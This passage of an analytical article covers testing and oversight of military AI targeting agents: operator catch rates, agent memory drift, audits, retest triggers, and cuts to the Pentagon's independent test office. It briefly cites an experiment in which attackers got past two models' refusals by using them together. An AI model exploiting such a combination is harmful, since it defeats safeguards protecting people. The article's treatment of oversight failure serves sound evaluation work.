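| The enemy | A fifth of the errors come from a new decoy, and operators catch 32 per cent of these | 80 per cent |

Each of the five changes would take the staff below the 90 per cent in the example threshold, but only the model update would give the software a new version number.

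An update can lower the share of errors that operators catch, even if the operators are as good as before. Suppose the old version made 20 errors in every 1,000 nominations. Fifteen were obvious, and operators caught 98 per cent of them. Five were subtle, and operators caught 74 per cent. If the update removes 12 of the obvious errors, most of the remaining errors are subtle, so the overall catch rate drops from 92 to 83 per cent. Operators now approve slightly fewer wrong targets, about 1.4 per 1,000 nominations instead of 1.6. A commander could sensibly keep the update, but should no longer assume that operators will catch nine errors in ten.

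Changes in an agent's memory are harder to track. Richard and colleagues describe an AI agent that maintains a picture of the sea around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. The relieving officer receives both the agent's guesses and the sensor detections, and cannot tell them apart. In the brigade, the software might guess on Monday that a yard belongs to a rocket unit. By Thursday it might list the yard as a "known launcher site" and count that label as extra evidence against any lorry that parks there. Freezing the memory would restore the system that testers examined, but also remove much of the reason for having the agent.

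Changes among the operators can reinforce each other. New operators learn the job from experienced ones, so they may never get into the habit of opening the raw image if their colleagues no longer do it. The enemy is also looking for tactics that get through. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned at an event covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that opponents "will try to counter our systems".

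### Why agents weaken the older methods

The usual way to handle expiry is to tie evidence to a version. Testers examine version 4.2, engineers freeze it, and any declared change triggers a new test. Richard and colleagues examined how well this and other established methods suit AI agents. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and worked out what each practice takes for granted. They identified eight assumptions, and argue that agents weaken all of them:

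- Testers can describe the system's behaviour, its inputs and its connections to other tools in advance (three assumptions).
- The system is stable, meaning that repeated trials are comparable, old evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change, and the goal remains the same (three assumptions).
- The parts behave together much as they did alone (one assumption).
- A human operator can supervise the system effectively (one assumption).

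An agent may move a task up its list of priorities because of new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent. A supervising officer who sees only the new list can't tell which has happened.

Adding an agent can also invalidate earlier test results. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two AI models each complied with less than 3 per cent of an attacker's harmful requests, but the attacker succeeded 43 per cent of the time by using them together. The experiment did not involve military software, so the effect may be larger or smaller in military systems, but it shows that passing separate tests is not enough to approve two models for use together.

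Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, without running experiments. Classified programmes may have solved some of them. The study is a good reason to doubt that an old test result still applies to an agent, but it is not evidence that any particular agent has failed.

They call the assumption about the human operator "supervisability". They discuss possible remedies for the other seven assumptions but do not assess this one. Assessing it would require experiments with people, which their documents did not cover, and a stable record of the agent's performance. They consider this the largest remaining gap and conclude that, until it is filled, promises of human oversight depend on an operator being present, without evidence that the operator is overseeing anything.

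The catch rate is still a usable measure for agents. But it describes the agent as it was on the day of the test, so testers have to remeasure it more often than for software that stays the same.

Richard and colleagues also give an example of how supervision can fade, in which an agent continually proposes new tasks for units as their condition changes. Officers approve more of its proposals over time, partly because the agent becomes more reliable and partly because approval becomes routine. Once they approve nearly everything, the agent is in effect making the decisions. Richard and colleagues recommend measuring how often operators reject proposals and recording why.

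### What to record and check

The National Academies advised the US Air Force in 2023 to test AI throughout its life instead of in separate phases. To do this for supervision, a force needs records that let somebody reconstruct a decision months later. For each nomination, the brigade's system could save:

- a copy of what the screen showed, because a link to a database entry is useless if the entry later changes
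- which pieces of evidence the operator opened, and for how long
- the decision, with a short reason for each rejection
- the software's version, its instructions and any stored memory it used
- the length of the queue and the hour of the shift

These records show what operators did, but not whether they were right. To find that out, independent analysts have to check a random sample of approvals. They should not see the AI's label or the operator's decision, and they need at least one source that the software has not filtered. For planned strikes, they should do this before launch, so that somebody can still stop the attack if they find a mistake.

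Suppose the software makes 5,000 nominations in a month and operators reject 150. Analysts check all 150 rejections and find that 90 of those nominations were wrong. They also check 300 of the 4,850 approvals and find 3 wrong targets, or 1 per cent. That suggests about 49 wrong approvals in total, so operators caught 90 of about 139 errors, or about 65 per cent.

This estimate is very uncertain. Finding 3 errors in a sample of 300 is compatible with anything from about 10 to 140 wrong approvals, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 39 to 90 per cent. If analysts instead checked 1,500 approvals and found 15 wrong targets, the range would narrow to roughly 53 to 77 per cent. At half an hour per check, that would take 750 hours a month, or about five full-time analysts. To save time, analysts could check a larger share of the approvals most likely to be wrong or to do serious harm,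 such as those made in under ten seconds or those for targets near houses. They would then have to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall rate.

### What a falling rejection rate means

Suppose operators rejected 55 of every 1,000 nominations in January but only 29 in June. The software may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking. The table shows how either change could produce this drop.

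| Per 1,000 nominations | January | June, with better software | June, with weaker supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 36 | 9 | 18 |
| Right nominations rejected | 19 | 20 | 11 |
| **All rejections** | **55** | **29** | **29** |
| **Wrong targets approved** | **4** | **1** | **22** |
| Catch rate | 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 45 per cent |

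An audit of the rejections alone would lead to the wrong conclusion. With better software, only 9 of the 29 rejections (31 per cent) are justified, so the operators seem to have become too quick to reject. With weaker supervision, 18 of the 29 (62 per cent) are justified, almost the same as in January. Operators who have stopped looking closely may still reject the most obvious mistakes.

The audit of approvals shows whether supervision has weakened, because auditors would find wrong targets about 22 times as often if it had. Time records are less conclusive, since practice also makes operators faster.

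Operators could also be tested in training each month, on an isolated copy of the software with errors planted among the cases. If they once caught 90 per cent of the errors and now catch 45 per cent of similarly difficult ones, they have lost either the skill or the habit of checking. If they still catch 90 per cent while wrong approvals rise in service, they can still recognise the errors, and the cause is more likely to be something about the job, such as a longer queue or a commander who dislikes refusals.

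A monthly session measures the crew more reliably than it measures any one operator. An operator who catches 90 per cent of errors on average has a 7 per cent chance of catching 7 or fewer out of 10. In a crew of 40 such operators, about three would do that badly each month by chance.

### When to retest and when to stop

The force also needs to know whether the software has changed. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent that testers approved, and regularly running a sample of recent real inputs through both that copy and the current version. Agents can give different answers to the same input, so testers first have to measure how much the frozen copy's answers vary when it is given the same input repeatedly.

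Suppose two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 15 of 500 vehicles, while the frozen copy and the fielded agent disagree on 60. The fielded agent has probably changed, but not necessarily for the worse, because it may have in memory a patrol report that the frozen copy never received. Analysts would have to examine the 60 vehicles to find out whether it is worse, and they would still learn nothing about the operators.

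A force should decide in advance which findings require action. The brigade could use the following triggers, though the numbers are only examples.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| The software gets a new model, new instructions or a new tool | A sample of operators takes a short test before everyone receives the change |
| The agent differs from its frozen copy by more than the normal variation | Analysts find the cause, and operators retest if the agent now makes different errors |
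| A third of the tested operators have left | Their replacements take the test |
| The crew's catch rate in training is below 85 per cent for two months | The commander slows the queue or adds a second reviewer, and the crew retests |
| A new decoy gets past the staff | Every target of that type needs a second source until the staff can recognise the decoy |
| Approved targets are wrong more often than those chosen by unaided staff | The force withdraws the software |

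Retesting after every small change would be impractical. Richard and colleagues point to US rules for medical devices, under which a manufacturer can agree a limited range of changes with the regulator in advance. The brigade could similarly allow a corrected map symbol without a retest, but require one for a new model.

They also recommend setting a condition under which test evidence expires and making someone responsible for what remains uncertain. That person needs the authority to withdraw the software and should not be an officer whose performance rating depends on the number of targets struck.

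### Who does the testing

In the United States, the armed services run most operational tests themselves. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee those tests independently and report to both the defence secretary and Congress. Independence matters because a service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a system has a strong interest in seeing it pass.

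In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that made it harder to field the best systems quickly. The order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year.

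The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the effects a year later. It found that the office had gone from 126 authorised civilian positions, of which 106 were filled, to 30, as Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) notes. The staffing figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 positions by January 2026, so the office has regained some capacity, though unevenly. The land warfare team had 19 positions before the cuts, 4 just after them and 5 in January.

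The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes outside their expertise. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps, which is worrying for testing whether a stop order gets through jamming. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. GAO did find that the changes had streamlined some processes.

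Coverage is thinnest for the systems that the Pentagon wants to field fastest. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of the "middle tier" of acquisition, a route that skips some of the traditional steps. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the office's list by February 2026. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests, but GAO's summary includes no examples of a service doing so.

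There are also doubts about the office's independence. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, cites sources who said the cuts were partly a response to the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project. This would be serious if true, but the sources are unnamed and the official explanation is different.

By the end of July 2026, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked for the reports to be restored (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). In the letter, they also note that Congress has since required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its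 legal duties. As of June, the office was still comparing its workload with its staffing.

Two months before the cuts, *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had recommended changes that would give testers more to do. It calls for programme offices to talk with testers and operators early and throughout development, and to keep revising their performance measures as missions change. It also calls for officials to turn broad principles for responsible AI into measures that testers can check, and for the Pentagon to supply shared simulation tools so that each programme does not build its own. Finally, it recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI. This would also help after fielding, because testers can't retest a crew after a component changes if they don't know the component is there.

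### A gap in the acquisition rules

Even a well-staffed test office depends on programme offices to plan for supervision. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether acquisition rules require them to. They traced an imaginary AI system that recommends targets to a human operator through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

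They found explicit guidance on how to test the AI, but only partial guidance on data, cybersecurity, management after fielding and human oversight. The pathway's core guidance has no document dedicated to human oversight of AI. Separate policies on responsible AI cover the subject, but the pathway has no fixed step before development begins at which somebody must verify that people can supervise the system. This hardly matters for the flight planner, because its users can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather.

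The rules also lack clear triggers for retraining or re-authorising a model after its performance changes. Lugo and Davis warn that a programme office may therefore treat a new model as an ordinary software update. They propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI. The support plan would have to state when to monitor, retrain, roll back and re-authorise a model, and planning would have to include human oversight.

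One analyst made all the ratings, so another might have judged some of the "partial" areas differently. The finding that a document is missing is firmer, because anyone can check the guidance for it. The gap may be somewhat smaller in practice than the study suggests, since its list of principal documents leaves out DoD's December 2024 manual, which sets requirements for human-machine integration. But that manual is written for testers, who may get involved after the programme office has settled the design, the staffing and the contract.

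### Fielding quickly and testing first

Supporters of faster fielding can rightly point to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which finds that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. Software that would help a staff avoid mistakes does no good while it waits for a test, and operators in the field will find faults that no tester thought of. The case for speed is stronger because test evidence expires. If suppliers update a model every three months and a full test takes four, the troops will never have a version that has passed.

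The case for independent testing first is that a force may conclude the software works if it records destroyed lorries as launchers. By the time it learns otherwise, it may have moved the analysts who did the work by hand to other jobs, which makes the software hard to withdraw. Shanahan considers it risky to skimp on testing for fear of losing to China, because the force will then discover on the battlefield that its systems do not work as intended.

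A rough calculation shows when a test is worth waiting for. Suppose a headquarters carries out 100 strikes a month. Unaided staff hit 8 wrong targets, and staff who supervise the software properly hit 2. If the software and its operators are sound, working unaided for a month while waiting for a test leads to 6 extra wrong strikes. But suppose operators can't catch the software's errors in the local conditions, and they hit 30 wrong targets a month for three months before anyone notices. Skipping the test then leads to 66 more wrong strikes than working unaided would have. If the test would reliably find the problem, waiting for it means fewer wrong strikes on average whenever the chance of such a problem is more than about 8 per cent.

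The argument for speed is stronger if waiting also leaves enemy launchers free to fire on a town, or if the test takes a year. It is therefore strong against long tests that start only when development has finished, but much weaker against a short independent check of whether operators catch errors. In the brigade example, that check took two long shifts of each operator's time, plus preparation.

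Testing earlier would also reduce the conflict. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for the Pentagon's test and engineering policies, including involving testers from the start and testing in repeated small steps with continual user feedback. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had not carried out any of the recommendations by August 2026.

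In an emergency, a commander may have good reason to approve software before its operators have passed the test. The approval could expire after a set period, perhaps 60 days, and the staff would then have to stop using the software unless its operators had passed.
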